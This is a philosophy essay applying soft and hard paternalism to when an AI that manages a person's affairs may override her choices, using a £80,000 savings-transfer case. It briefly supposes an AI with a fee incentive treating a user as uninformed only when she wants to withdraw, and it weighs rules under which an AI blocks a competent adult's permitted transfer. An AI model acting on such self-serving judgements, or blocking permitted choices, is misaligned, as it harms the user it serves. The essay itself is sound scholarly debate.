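# Soft paternalism for AI: overriding choices only when they are non-voluntary, uninformed or made without capacity

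## How soft paternalism differs from a welfare floor

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. Philosophers still argue about it largely in the terms John Stuart Mill set in *On Liberty* (1859), and often use one of his examples. A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official, or any bystander, could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since a person is free when he can do what he wants, and this man does not want to fall into the water.

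Mill held that an adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him, and he also limited the bridge example. If the bridge is dangerous but may well hold, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Other people may warn him but must then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Mill would have let an informed daredevil cross even though the fall would hurt him just as much, so the case for stopping the man by force rests on his knowledge and state of mind.

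A version of this problem arises for AI systems that act on people's behalf. An assistant that can pay bills and move savings can also refuse to, so its designers have to decide when it may refuse. Some proposals would let the AI override a choice that would leave the person below a minimum level of welfare. Another approach, closer to Mill's bridge example, would let it override a choice only if the choice is non-voluntary, uninformed or made without decision-making capacity. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Overriding a choice means preventing, reversing or replacing it, so warning, asking and advising don't count.

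### Hard and soft paternalism

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gave the classic definition of paternalism as, roughly, interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer exclusively to that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. His examples include laws requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, bans on swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty, and compulsory saving for retirement. Kalle Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012) adds a condition about consent, under which a surgeon who removes some of a patient's organs is not acting paternalistically if the patient has agreed to the operation.

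A helmet law binds both the rider who has weighed the risk and prefers to ride without a helmet and the rider who never thought about it. In *Harm to Self*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) treated the difference between those two riders as fundamental. A hard paternalist counts it as a reason for a law that it protects competent adults from the harmful consequences "even of their fully voluntary choices". A soft paternalist would let the state prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is voluntary.

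The second half of that formula applies to the bridge case. The official does not know whether the man means to fall in. Feinberg reasoned that people rarely walk onto unsafe bridges on purpose and more often do it by mistake, so the official may presume a mistake and hold the man until he can ask him. If the man still wants to cross after hearing about the danger, the soft paternalist has no further ground for holding him.

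Feinberg's case for drawing the line at voluntariness starts from a principle nearly everyone accepts, that we may protect a person from what other people choose to do to him. A choice that results from ignorance, coercion, derangement, drugs or another defect on Feinberg's list may not come from the person's own will. Non-voluntary choices are "the genuine choices of no one at all", and so "no less foreign to him" than somebody else's. In one illustration, a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs flies into a frenzy and seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Stopping him protects him from the frenzy. In another, a drunk and ill-informed man agrees to a proposal very dangerous to his interests. Others may block the deal that night, but if he agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, only hard paternalism would justify continuing to block it. Feinberg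 thought the name "soft paternalism" misleading and would have preferred "soft anti-paternalism".

Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, finds it exaggerated to claim that insufficiently voluntary choices are foreign to the person who makes them. Some people are impetuous by character and like being so. If a man decides on impulse to race his car along a winding, foggy road, his choice may fall well short of fully voluntary, yet he may identify with it completely and resent anybody who takes his keys. Arneson adds that Feinberg was too quick to dismiss a "hard" anti-paternalist, who would protect any choice that a competent adult makes free of coercion, however confused. Feinberg compared a person's authority over their own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory, but a nation can base its economic policy on delusions without giving its neighbours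 a right to intervene by force.

The example of the impetuous driver is a reason not to treat haste as an alien force. It is a much weaker reason not to treat deception that way, because hardly anyone identifies with having believed a lie. In *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, Jason Hanna (2018) concludes more generally that most opponents of paternalism depend on the distinction between hard and soft paternalism, and that this distinction is surprisingly difficult to draw well. A rule for AI can probably rely on a weaker claim than Feinberg's. The usual reason to defer to someone's choice is that she knew roughly what she was choosing and was free to choose something else. If she did not know, or was not free, that reason is weaker, whether or not her choice is as foreign to her as a stranger's.

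### The two rules

Feinberg was writing about the state, and mainly about what it may make criminal. Carried over to an AI that acts for someone, soft paternalism yields the second of these two rules:

- A welfare floor: the AI may override a choice that would leave the person below a set minimum of well-being.
- A soft-paternalist trigger: the AI may override a choice only if it is non-voluntary, uninformed or made without capacity.

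Whether a welfare floor permits overriding a choice depends on where the choice leaves the person, whereas soft paternalism looks at how the person came to choose. Because a floor also applies to informed and competent adults, it is a form of hard paternalism, though a restricted one that leaves alone every choice whose results stay above the floor.

A designer could set the welfare floor at the minimum amounts of what Feinberg called welfare interests, the things nearly everyone needs whatever they want from life. Arneson's summary of them includes continued life, health, mental acuity, food and shelter, some property, and security against attack and fraud. But Feinberg would not have used them to overrule anyone's voluntary choice, and he allowed for rare people who lack even these interests. His example is a mystic whose drug-induced trances damage his liver and who regards physical health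 as a distraction.

Medicine already relies largely on a soft paternalist rule, informed consent. *Consent to treatment*, patient guidance from Britain's National Health Service, gives three conditions for valid consent. The consent must be voluntary, without pressure from staff, friends or family. It must be informed, so the patient has heard the benefits and risks, any reasonable alternatives and what will happen without treatment. The patient must also have capacity, which the guidance explains as understanding the information and being able to use it to decide (the legal test is more detailed). When an adult meets all three conditions, clinicians must respect the decision, even if refusing treatment will lead to the patient's death. A welfare floor could hardly allow such a refusal, since death falls below almost any minimum.

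If a patient lacks capacity and has appointed nobody to decide for them, clinicians may give the treatment they believe is in the patient's best interests. The law does not always limit intervention to people who lack capacity. According to the NHS, the Mental Health Act can allow a hospital to hold someone who attempted suicide while competent and who refuses treatment for a severe mental health condition.

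### A defect alone gives no reason to interfere

For Feinberg, a defective choice may be overridden only if it is also dangerous. He gives the example of a drunkard who chooses a ham sandwich for lunch. The drunkard's choice may be thoroughly non-voluntary, but it endangers nobody, so there is nothing to protect him from.

Feinberg sorted risks by whether they are reasonable and whether the person takes them voluntarily. Hard and soft paternalists agree about most of these cases. Neither would interfere with an ordinary, voluntary risk such as driving a car, or with a drunk man eating a sandwich for lunch. Both could justify stopping a drunk man from driving at high speed, even on an empty private road where he can hurt only himself. They disagree about unreasonable risks that people take voluntarily. Feinberg's example is smoking, though he put a question mark after it.

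Soft paternalism and a welfare floor both aim partly to protect welfare. Under a welfare floor, a bad enough outcome is sufficient for the AI to override a choice. Under soft paternalism, the AI needs a prospect of harm before it has reason to examine the choice, and it may override the choice only if it then finds that it was non-voluntary, uninformed or made without capacity.

### The savings case

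Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells the AI that manages her accounts to put all her savings, £80,000, into one venture tonight. In version A, she is clear-headed and knows she may lose everything. In version B, a fraudster has deceived her about the venture. In version C, she is in a manic episode, which can distort judgement. In version D, her partner is threatening her to make her send the money. Suppose also that losing the money would put her below the welfare floor, and that the floor applies when there is a serious risk of this, not only when it is certain.

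| Version | Her situation | Welfare floor | Soft-paternalist trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informed and clear-headed | May override | May not override |
| B | A fraudster has deceived her | May override | May override: uninformed |
| C | She is in a manic episode | May override | May override, if the episode has removed her capacity for this decision |
| D | Her partner is threatening her | May override | May override: non-voluntary |

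The welfare floor gives the same answer in every version because she stands to lose the same amount of money in each. The two rules conflict in Version A, where Mill's view supports soft paternalism. *On Liberty* leaves people's spending to their own judgement once they have met their obligations. Because the venture risks a loss but doesn't guarantee one, Mill would have allowed no more than a warning.

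A floor is not always the more protective rule. If the woman has a pension large enough to keep her above the minimum with no savings at all, the floor permits no override in any version, not even to stop the fraudster, while the trigger permits the same overrides as before. In the original case, the two rules can also diverge over time. If the woman in version C recovers and, knowing the risks, repeats her instruction a month later, she is in the same position as the woman in version A, so the AI must send the money under the trigger but is still allowed to refuse under the floor.

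In versions B and D another person is wronging her, so one could defend stopping the transfer as preventing harm by someone else, without appealing to paternalism. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp once argued that soft paternalism is always the prevention of harm by others. Feinberg agreed about cases with a second party but disagreed about the rest, because when the problem is only ignorance or intoxication, there is no other person for the law to restrain. If the venture in version C is honest and its owners don't know about her illness, it is hard to say that anyone is wronging her, so soft paternalism has to justify the override by itself.

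The AI may learn very little from the instruction alone. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a governance framework for AI with a humanlike manner, warns that a user under coercion may state her decision firmly, so surface consent is no evidence of autonomy. It directs attention to whether the user had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. The woman in version D may understand every fact about the venture and reason faultlessly about her partner's threats, and her message could match the one in version A word for word. The AI can apply the floor if it has her bank balance and a forecast for the venture, but to apply the trigger it needs to know things about her evening that she may be trying to hide.

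### Why the trigger appeals to people who want AI to defer

Despite that difficulty, the trigger suits a common view of how AI systems should treat their users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not train models to pick which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Under the specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from such documents, the AI should regard users as intelligent adults who can judge what is good for them, since they will live with the results of their decisions.

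These are general commitments, and OpenAI's worry about morality concerns the good of society more than that of the single user. Still, a designer who shares these commitments will find a welfare floor awkward. Somebody has to set the minimum, and it is far from obvious whether that means six months' rent or a pension that lasts to age ninety. Somebody also has to tell the woman in version A, who may prefer being poor to never having tried, that her own ranking of those two lives does not count. A designer who uses the trigger seems to need no theory of the good life and no minimum that everyone would accept. The AI can block the transfers in B and D and leave A alone, on the ground that the choice is really hers only in A.

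Version A shows the drawback of soft paternalism. Arneson observes that an unlucky person can make a long series of highly voluntary choices that all end in disaster, while a lucky one can live very well without ever choosing so carefully. Arneson considers it a mistake "to make a fetish of voluntary choice". Anyone who adopts the trigger must accept that the AI may expect the woman to lose everything, tell her so as plainly as it can, and then send the money.

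## Deciding which defects make a choice non-voluntary

Version A of the savings case is easy because nothing is wrong with the woman's choice. Most real choices have some defect, because people decide while tired, worried, in a hurry or without all the facts. Anyone who builds a soft-paternalist trigger has to say which of these defects can make a choice non-voluntary, and how severe they must be to do so.

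### Five defects

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg listed everything that counts against the voluntariness of a choice for any moral or legal purpose. His list has about twenty entries, from infancy to headaches. Arneson's shorter summary lists five defects.

Coercion or duress is the clearest defect. A man who signs a will at gunpoint prefers signing to dying, but the will is invalid. Feinberg also included choices forced by nature, such as a captain's choice to throw his cargo overboard to save the ship from a storm, and terms that a hard bargainer extracts from someone in a much weaker position.

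A mistake of fact can make a choice completely non-voluntary. Feinberg's example is a diner who shakes arsenic over his scrambled eggs because he thinks it is salt.

A person may also be in an emotional state that prevents clear thought, such as rage, extreme agitation or depression. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* adds grief, so a widow's decision to sell the family home the week after the funeral might count as non-voluntary. Feinberg put exhaustion, pain and drink in the same category.

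Faulty reasoning includes the mistake of a careful man who means to drink moderately but loses count and is ill the next day. Feinberg separated slips like this from choices that are merely unreasonable. Thousands of people know what seat belts do and still decide they aren't worth the bother. Feinberg thought this was bad judgement, but he counted it as their own and their choice as voluntary.

Finally, people sometimes choose without much consideration, as when a couple on holiday sign for a timeshare at the end of a sales talk.

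Feinberg did not think that a strong emotion or a short deadline always counts against a choice. A person can voluntarily stop doing favours for someone who wronged him, even if he decides in anger. A boxing judge with sixty seconds to decide can still decide voluntarily. Some tiredness may even help by calming a person's nerves.

### Why Feinberg asked only for "voluntary enough"

Feinberg ranked choices on a single scale of voluntariness, and each defect moves a choice down it. At the bottom are movements that are hardly choices, such as falling when somebody pushes you, and gross mistakes, such as mistaking arsenic for salt. At the top are choices made by a calm, competent adult who has all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Nearly everything people do falls in between, so Feinberg needed a cut-off above which a choice is "voluntary enough" that others must leave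 it alone.

Aristotle's account of voluntary action would put that cut-off too low. He counted an act as voluntary unless compulsion or ignorance of the circumstances produced it, and he counted very little as compulsion. For him, a man who does something shameful because a tyrant holds his children acts voluntarily, and so may drunkards and infants. This account suited his purpose of deciding whom to praise and blame, but a soft paternalist who adopted it could protect hardly anyone.

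Feinberg's first standard for voluntariness was too demanding. In a 1971 paper that he reprinted in *Social Philosophy*, he modelled full voluntariness on what Aristotle called deliberate choice, which requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed reasoning. By 1986 he had concluded that relatively few acts meet this standard. If the state could interfere with every dangerous choice that fell short of it, soft paternalism would differ little in practice from hard paternalism.

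Feinberg also set a higher cut-off for riskier and less reversible choices, and he let it vary with the background conditions we take for granted. Suppose a prisoner nine years into a fifty-year sentence can be released after one more year if he spends that year as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with somebody living freely, he has almost no choice. But if we take prison as given, he can agree voluntarily, provided nobody drugs him, threatens to beat him or lies about the danger. In another of Feinberg's examples, a headache may invalidate a person's consent to something complicated but not his decision to take an aspirin.

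Feinberg gave no formula for combining defects, and he doubted that one can always say, even in principle, which of two acts is more voluntary. A court can manage without a formula because it hears each case at length. If software has to sort thousands of instructions, somebody must decide beforehand whether fatigue plus a small factual error makes a choice less voluntary than a moderate threat does.

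### Pressure from other people and barriers inside the person

Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009) argue in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* that a decision to join a medical study is involuntary only if it results from an influence that is external, intentional, illegitimate and causally linked to the choice. Threats can meet this test because they come from other people, but grief and addiction can't because they are conditions of the person choosing.

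The word "external" excludes confusion, fear and unreasonable hope. One cited example is a man who said that hallucinated voices had told him to confess to a murder. The US Supreme Court upheld his confession because he offered no evidence that the police had coerced him. "Intentional" excludes poverty and a lack of other treatments, since nobody arranged these to influence the patient.

An influence is illegitimate if generally accepted moral norms give the person exerting it no right to do so. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave unless he joins a treatment study for his drinking, but his doctor may not threaten to stop treating him if he refuses. If the husband already meant to enrol, his decision is voluntary even if the doctor threatens him, because the threat did not cause it.

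Appelbaum and colleagues have partly legal reasons for drawing the line here. Duress or undue influence from another person can invalidate a contract, a will or a confession, and they wanted a concept that fits this law and that researchers can apply. They also mention psychological studies that trace actions to unconscious processes beginning before the person is aware of deciding. If voluntariness required conscious control, perhaps no act would be voluntary, and courts avoid this problem by looking for interference from somebody else. Appelbaum and colleagues also don't want a standard under which no poor person could consent to research. Their scheme still gives a confused patient some protection, since he may fail the separate test of capacity.

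The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* objects that relying on the courts' view of voluntariness begs the ethical question. Even if courts have treated voluntariness as freedom from interference by others, internal barriers may still be real, and the law may be wrong to ignore them.

Addiction is the usual test case. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Louis Charland holds that addiction can make a choice non-voluntary because in some settings it almost guarantees what the person will choose. If researchers offer free heroin to someone dependent on it, her consent may be no more valid than if she had not understood the facts.

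Predictability can't be the whole reason, though. We can predict that a devout Muslim will refuse pork without thinking the refusal involuntary. Charland's argument is more convincing if the addiction leaves the person unable to refuse even when she has good reason to and wants to. This narrower claim does not cover everyone who gives in to a craving. Feinberg observed that a smoker who lights another cigarette against his own better judgement need not be acting under compulsion or an irresistible passion.

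Addiction may also affect some of a person's decisions and not others. The Victorian Web treats the decision to start taking an addictive drug as free and the later "choices" to continue as impaired. Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 88 participants in clinical trials, including a 38-year-old man who had used cocaine for about a decade and whose former partner had thrown him out. He joined a treatment study partly for the $1,100 payment and partly to get away from his surroundings and clear his head. These reasons make sense, and his addiction doesn't obviously justify dismissing them. A rule that counts addiction as a defect would do better to cover only decisions about the drug, and perhaps about money to buy it.

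The psychiatrist Laura Weiss Roberts takes a much broader view of what can make a choice less voluntary. She describes voluntarism, her word for the capacity to choose voluntarily, as ideally the ability to act on one's authentic sense of what is good, right and best, given one's situation, values and history. Symptoms of illness, psychological issues, religious and cultural values, a person's stage of development and the complexity of the decision can all limit it. Appelbaum and colleagues reply that her account assumes an authentic choice that exists apart from everything that influences a person, and that nobody could apply it in a research setting.

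The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a different complaint, that Roberts fails to separate strong but understandable feelings from more plausible threats to voluntariness, such as addiction. A woman terrified by a cancer diagnosis may agree to surgery partly out of fear, and her fear is a sensible response to her situation. An AI using Roberts's list could find fault with almost any important decision, because important decisions tend to be complicated and frightening. Feinberg's 1971 standard has the same problem. A workable list would probably contain illegitimate pressure from others and a few internal conditions that make it hard for a person to choose differently.

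### The impulsive driver

Arneson's impetuous driver, who identifies with his rash decision to race along a foggy road, is a problem for any list that includes haste.

Feinberg had already accepted in *Harm to Self* that a rash choice can be a person's own, and he discussed similar examples from Arneson's earlier work. In one, Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights* would no doubt reason better if psychotherapy rid him of his self-destructive passion for Catherine. Feinberg agreed that nobody should force the therapy on him. Some people prefer a life of impulse and risk, even if it is short, and their choices represent them faithfully although they seldom deliberate. He suggested that in most contexts a choice is voluntary if it faithfully expresses the person's settled values and preferences. He used this idea to defend motorcyclists who ride without helmets because they love danger, and under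 it the driver would also keep his keys.

This gives a sensible answer about the driver, but it fails as a definition. Arneson points out that people sometimes act voluntarily against their settled values, and Feinberg had conceded that a person may choose to act out of character. A cautious accountant can decide to be reckless for one night. Acting in character doesn't guarantee that a choice is voluntary either, since a habitual drunk acts in character when he drives drunk.

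Haste and uncharacteristic behaviour therefore work better as reasons to look for a defect than as defects themselves. If an AI found the driver sober, informed and under no threat, it would have to leave him alone.

### Whether every imprudent choice is impaired

In *Paternalism and Impairment* (2011), Hanna objects more generally that the exception for impaired choices threatens to justify nearly all beneficial interference, because all imprudent choices are impaired. One way to fill in the reasoning is that a choice that is bad by the chooser's own standards must result from a failure of deliberation or self-control, such as overlooking a risk, giving too little weight to her future or yielding to a temptation she had meant to resist. If such failures remove the protection of autonomy, autonomy protects only prudent choices, which a paternalist would not want to interfere with.

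Hanna's book *In Our Best Interest* (2018) applies a similar argument to smoking. As its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, decisions to smoke nearly always involve some impaired deliberation or impaired attention to the weight of the smoker's own values. Feinberg opposed a ban on smoking, so he would need to explain why these impairments don't justify one.

His best reply is that impairment comes in degrees, and a choice can still count as voluntary if the impairment stays within limits. He also denies that imprudence always involves impairment. A smoker who has faced the medical facts and prefers the pleasure may simply rank pleasure and long life differently from his doctor.

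But Hanna can still ask where the limits come from. If a designer sets them wherever interference would do the most good, the rule amounts to hard paternalism. To avoid this, the designer would have to base them on whether the person could take in the facts, weigh them and act on the result. An ordinary smoker can usually do all of this and a delirious patient can't. Many cases in between will stay disputed, which is a weakness of the rule but doesn't make the distinction meaningless.

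Hanna also argues in *Paternalism and Impairment* that opponents of paternalism have no convincing way to show that autonomy fails to protect impaired choices, such as those caused by emotional distress. This is a good objection to counting grief as a defect that makes a choice non-voluntary. The widow who sells her home may be overwhelmed, but her grief comes from what she valued most, and it would be strange to treat it as something foreign to her. The objection is weak when applied to threats or fraud, because somebody else has then interfered with her choice.

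Others have less reason to defer to a grieving seller if grief leaves her unable to take in the price she is accepting. If she can take it in, her sadness alone doesn't justify stopping the sale. The list of defects that trigger an override could therefore include that inability and omit grief. Hanna concludes that we should probably accept hard paternalism. A designer reluctant to go that far can shorten the list instead, but the AI would then leave alone many foolish choices that people will regret.

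Hanna is also suspicious of measures meant only to make choices more voluntary. Feinberg would require motorcyclists to take a safety course, with films of collisions and a simple exam, before letting them decide whether to wear helmets. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hanna thinks this position is unstable. Either the course serves the rider's interests against her wishes, in which case there is nothing distinctively wrong with paternalism, or it is impermissible hard paternalism, because it restricts her freedom to decide the conditions under which she chooses.

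Feinberg could answer that the state can't tell informed riders from ignorant ones, and that it burdens the informed only as a side effect of protecting the ignorant. This justification is weaker for an AI that deals with one person at a time, because it can often ask her what she already knows.

### Two women and one transfer

In version D of the savings case, the woman's partner threatens her to make her send the £80,000. The pressure is external and intentional, but whether it is illegitimate depends on what he said. A threat of violence is clearly illegitimate, but "Invest or I'm leaving" may not be, given the latitude Appelbaum and colleagues allow spouses. On their account, the threat must also have caused the transfer, so the choice is still voluntary if she had firmly decided last week to invest.

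She may also be afraid of a threat he never made. Appelbaum and colleagues think a misperception like this may leave a choice legally voluntary, though it remains an ethical problem.

Feinberg added that whether an act is voluntary depends on how we describe it. If the partner has threatened to hurt her, she is not voluntarily investing her savings. She may still be voluntarily, and sensibly, choosing the least dangerous option he has left her. Blocking the payment would protect her money but take that option away.

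In another version of the case, there is no partner and the woman has always been impulsive. She bought her flat after one viewing and left two careers at a day's notice. She hears about the venture at dinner, and before the meal ends she tells the AI to send the money, knowing that she may lose everything. The AI should do so, even though her choice fails for lack of consideration on a literal reading of the five defects. On Feinberg's fuller account, the choice is in character and voluntary, though with this much at stake he would want to be surer of it. Appelbaum and colleagues would find no outside influence to object to.

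If her records showed thirty years of cautious saving, the same instruction would be a reason to ask what had changed. The answer might be mania, a threat, or a decision to live differently, and the records alone would not show which.

To turn all this into a rule, a designer would have to specify at least the following:

- Which threats are illegitimate, and whether the answer differs for a partner, an employer and a lender.
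- Whether hardship counts. Feinberg's list has room for natural dangers and hard bargains, while Appelbaum and colleagues exclude poverty.
- Which internal conditions count, and for which decisions. An addiction to gambling might bear on a transfer to a casino and have no bearing on the rent.
- Whether haste is a defect or only a reason to check for one.
- Whether the defect must have caused the choice, and how the AI could estimate what the person would have done without it.
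- The background for comparison: the person's actual circumstances, as with the prisoner, or normal ones.
- How several mild defects combine, and where "voluntary enough" begins.
- What evidence the AI may use. Feinberg warned against inferring an illness from an odd choice and then using the illness to show that the choice was non-voluntary. He required some independent sign of impairment.

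## Deciding when a choice is uninformed

The trigger has to distinguish the ignorance of the diner who shook arsenic over his eggs from that of the clear-headed woman in version A of the savings case. He was missing one fact, while she is missing many, such as how much cash the venture has left and what its competitors are planning, yet her choice is her own.

### What doctors must tell patients

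Medical law has long dealt with the related question of how much a doctor must tell a patient. The usual answer is that the doctor must disclose the material facts, roughly those that matter to the decision. Courts have disagreed about whose opinion determines which facts are material.

English law used to let doctors decide what patients needed to be told. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), the judge held that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Sidaway (1985) extended this test to the disclosure of risks. Pugh (2020) points out in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* that the profession could then justify not disclosing a risk by arguing that patients who knew about it would refuse treatment that was good for them. It could even justify withholding something the patient had asked about.

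Other courts have looked to what a reasonable patient would want to know. In the American case Canterbury v Spence (1972), a surgeon had not told a young man that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. The weakness of this standard is that reasonable people weigh the same risks differently. Pugh gives the example of a professional athlete choosing between two painkillers after surgery. The more effective one protects him better from a potentially fatal pneumonia but carries a very small risk of damage to the spinal cord. Many patients would hardly think about that risk, but the athlete believes life with paralysis would not be worth living.

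In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), an obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. If the same test applied to an AI that has read years of somebody's messages, the AI would be expected to know a lot about which risks matter to that person.

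### Ignorance that makes consent invalid

In English law, a patient's consent is valid if he knew in broad terms what the procedure was, even if the doctor broke these rules. If he didn't know that much, the treatment may be battery. If he did, but the doctor left out a material risk, the doctor may be negligent.

Pugh defends this distinction by appeal to autonomy. A man who agrees to a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile can't be choosing by his own values, because he doesn't know what he is choosing. If he knows what the operation does, he can choose by his own values even without knowing the exact odds of a complication. Similarly, Pugh argues that consent is invalid if the patient doesn't know that an operation carries any risk, but that not knowing how large the risk is doesn't invalidate it.

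A designer would therefore be wrong to use the Montgomery standard as the trigger for overriding a choice. The standard governs what advisers must tell people, and an AI that manages someone's money should probably meet it. But the AI can have a duty to tell the woman a fact without having the right to block her transfer because she doesn't know it.

Pugh's line seems too lenient at the extremes. Someone who thinks a one-in-two chance of death is one in a million knows there is some risk, but she hardly knows what she is agreeing to. The idea of "deal-breakers" covers her case better. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, uses this term for facts that would decide whether a person goes ahead. He borrows an example from Tom Dougherty in which Courtney agrees to store a friend's antique skis, and neither of them knows that the skis were Stalin's. Courtney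 refuses on principle to store anything that once belonged to a dictator. Few people would consider the skis' history material, but it is decisive for her.

Taylor thinks that ignorance of a deal-breaker can undermine consent but not autonomy. He compares two patients who will take a blood-pressure drug only if it has no sexual side effects. Both doctors say it has none, but one is lying and the other is sincerely mistaken. Both patients take the drug with the same false belief, yet only the first has lost any autonomy, because his doctor was directing his decision. Taylor argues that a fact about the drug can't settle whether the patient was directing himself.

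If this is right, an investor who has made a mistake is still running her own life, and the case for stopping her is weaker than the case for protecting someone from a fraudster. But an AI that sends money for her needs her authorisation, which her mistake might undermine. The AI could then have a reason to decline her instruction but no right to stop her from making the payment herself.

### Not told, not understood, not believed

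A person can lack a fact because nobody told her, because she didn't understand it, or because she didn't believe it. Disclosure fixes only the first of these problems, and Pugh argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an autonomous choice. A patient with a bleeding wound can agree to a bandage without any explanation, while another can hear a full list of risks and take in none of them. An AI therefore can't assume that someone is informed just because it has shown her a warning. Understanding is also one of the four abilities in the usual test of capacity, but a person's failure to understand may only mean that the AI explained something badly.

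Disbelief is harder to deal with. Suppose the AI tells the woman that most ventures of this kind fail, and she understands the warning but replies that this one won't. If her disbelief counts as ignorance, the AI may override anyone who disagrees with it about something important. Taylor observes that Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them, while Catholics accept transfusions because they believe it doesn't. At least one of these beliefs is presumably false, but both groups seem to be deciding for themselves.

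If disbelief never made a choice uninformed, though, the AI could do nothing for a fraud victim who dismissed its warning. A workable compromise would count disbelief only about particular facts the person could check, such as whether a company exists. Disbelief about forecasts or religious doctrines would not count. She could still reject the AI's forecast for the venture, even though it may well be much better than hers.

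### An adviser who knows far more than the person

Doctors know more than their patients about medicine, but usually not about their patients' marriages, jobs and bank accounts. An AI could soon know more than its user about nearly everything that bears on her decisions. She might choose an investment after reading one brochure, when the AI has studied thousands of failed companies. Compared with what the AI knows, that choice is uninformed, and so are her choices of flat, career and husband. If that were enough to justify an override, the AI would be allowed to stop any voluntary choice that it expected to harm her. This would be hard paternalism, and it would allow more overrides than a welfare floor.

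A designer might have the AI aim for the choice a person would make if she knew everything relevant. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) includes a formal theory of this kind of intervention. In the theory, someone with better information and power over another person's options can try to bring about her fully informed choice, even if the intervener is partly self-interested. But the intervener can also benefit from mistakes that push her towards the option the intervener prefers. If an AI's owner earned a fee on her investment, the AI would have an incentive to treat her as uninformed when she wanted to withdraw but not when she wanted to invest.

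Nobody can check the answer independently, either. The woman can't say what she would choose if she knew everything the AI knows, because she doesn't know it, so everyone has to rely on the AI's prediction. The trigger needs limits that depend less on this prediction.

### Counting only facts she would regard as decisive

One limit is to treat a choice as uninformed only when the person doesn't know about a deal-breaker. The AI may know a thousand things about the venture that the woman doesn't, but most of them would make no difference to her. A founder's conviction for fraud probably would. She could tell the AI some deal-breakers in advance, such as that she will never invest in weapons.

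The AI still has to predict her reaction to anything she hasn't listed. People are also not always good judges of which facts matter. Pugh describes a patient who keeps taking antibiotics and doesn't think it matters that her infection is viral, even though antibiotics don't work against viruses.

People can also give a fact too much weight. In another of Pugh's examples, a man who is terrified of a heart attack asks his doctor how to reduce his risk. Exercise is the best way, but vigorous exercise raises the risk while it lasts. One study of healthy adults found one cardiac event for about every 2.9 million hours of activity. If the doctor mentions this added risk, the man may give up the exercise that would protect him. The fact would decide his choice, but only because his fear is out of proportion to the risk.

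Under Pugh's own test, information is material if the patient needs it to appreciate facts that give him considerable reasons for or against a treatment, and if ordinary people can use it in rational deliberation. This resolves the case of the heart patient, but it requires the adviser to judge which of his reactions are rational. An AI adviser would therefore be assessing his reasons as well as his knowledge of the facts.

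The same difficulty arises with desires. Arneson points out that a desire can rest on a factual mistake, so that correcting the mistake would remove the desire. Suppose the woman wants to back the venture because she wrongly believes that her late brother designed its product. Feinberg's principles would allow others to hold her back until they can correct the belief. This seems right for a single belief that is easy to check. But most desires depend partly on beliefs about the world, and a very knowledgeable AI could probably find an error behind almost any of them. Arneson adds that Feinberg's standard goes some way towards the view that a person's good is whatever she would want if informed.

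### Informing before overriding

Mill allowed an official to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge because there was no time to warn him. An AI nearly always has time to send a message before a payment goes through, so a better limit is that it must try to supply the missing fact before overriding a choice as uninformed. *Knowledge and Freedom* also discusses giving people information as an alternative to intervening directly.

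This limit does more than the deal-breaker test to solve the problem of an adviser who knows far more than the person being advised. When the AI knows more than the woman, it has a reason to inform her, but it may no longer override her choice just because she knew less. The AI also doesn't have to predict what she would do with the fact, because it can tell her and find out.

The AI would usually inform her better by stating the one or two facts most likely to change her mind. Telling her everything it knew about the venture would leave her no better able to decide, and a long briefing may also be less reliable. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes research that checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots arguing about politics. Arguments packed with facts were the most persuasive, but the more facts they contained, the less accurate they tended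 to be.

### Choosing not to know

Some people would rather not know the facts. They might decline a genetic test, or tell the AI to send the money without sharing its analysis. Taylor quotes the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes, who wrote that anyone choosing to remain ignorant of relevant information is following "a path without autonomy". Hanna sees a problem with extending this to the decision to stay ignorant, because it "would imply that one can never voluntarily choose not to inform oneself".

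Hanna also poses a dilemma about people who are responsible for their own ignorance. Imagine a man who buys a motorbike and throws away the safety leaflet unread. If his ignorance makes his decision to ride non-voluntary, others may interfere with anyone who doesn't bother to find out about a danger, which is more interference than soft paternalists want. If his decision is still voluntary because he caused his own ignorance, others must leave people alone even when their carelessness is about to kill them, which is less interference than soft paternalists want.

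Pugh's distinction between knowing that there is a risk and knowing its size makes this dilemma less severe. A woman who says "I know I could lose everything, and I don't want the figures" already knows the most important fact. She has chosen not to know the details, and the AI should respect that. The motorcyclist who knows that bikes are dangerous is in much the same position. But if the leaflet warned that the brakes on his model fail without notice, he didn't knowingly accept that danger by throwing the leaflet away.

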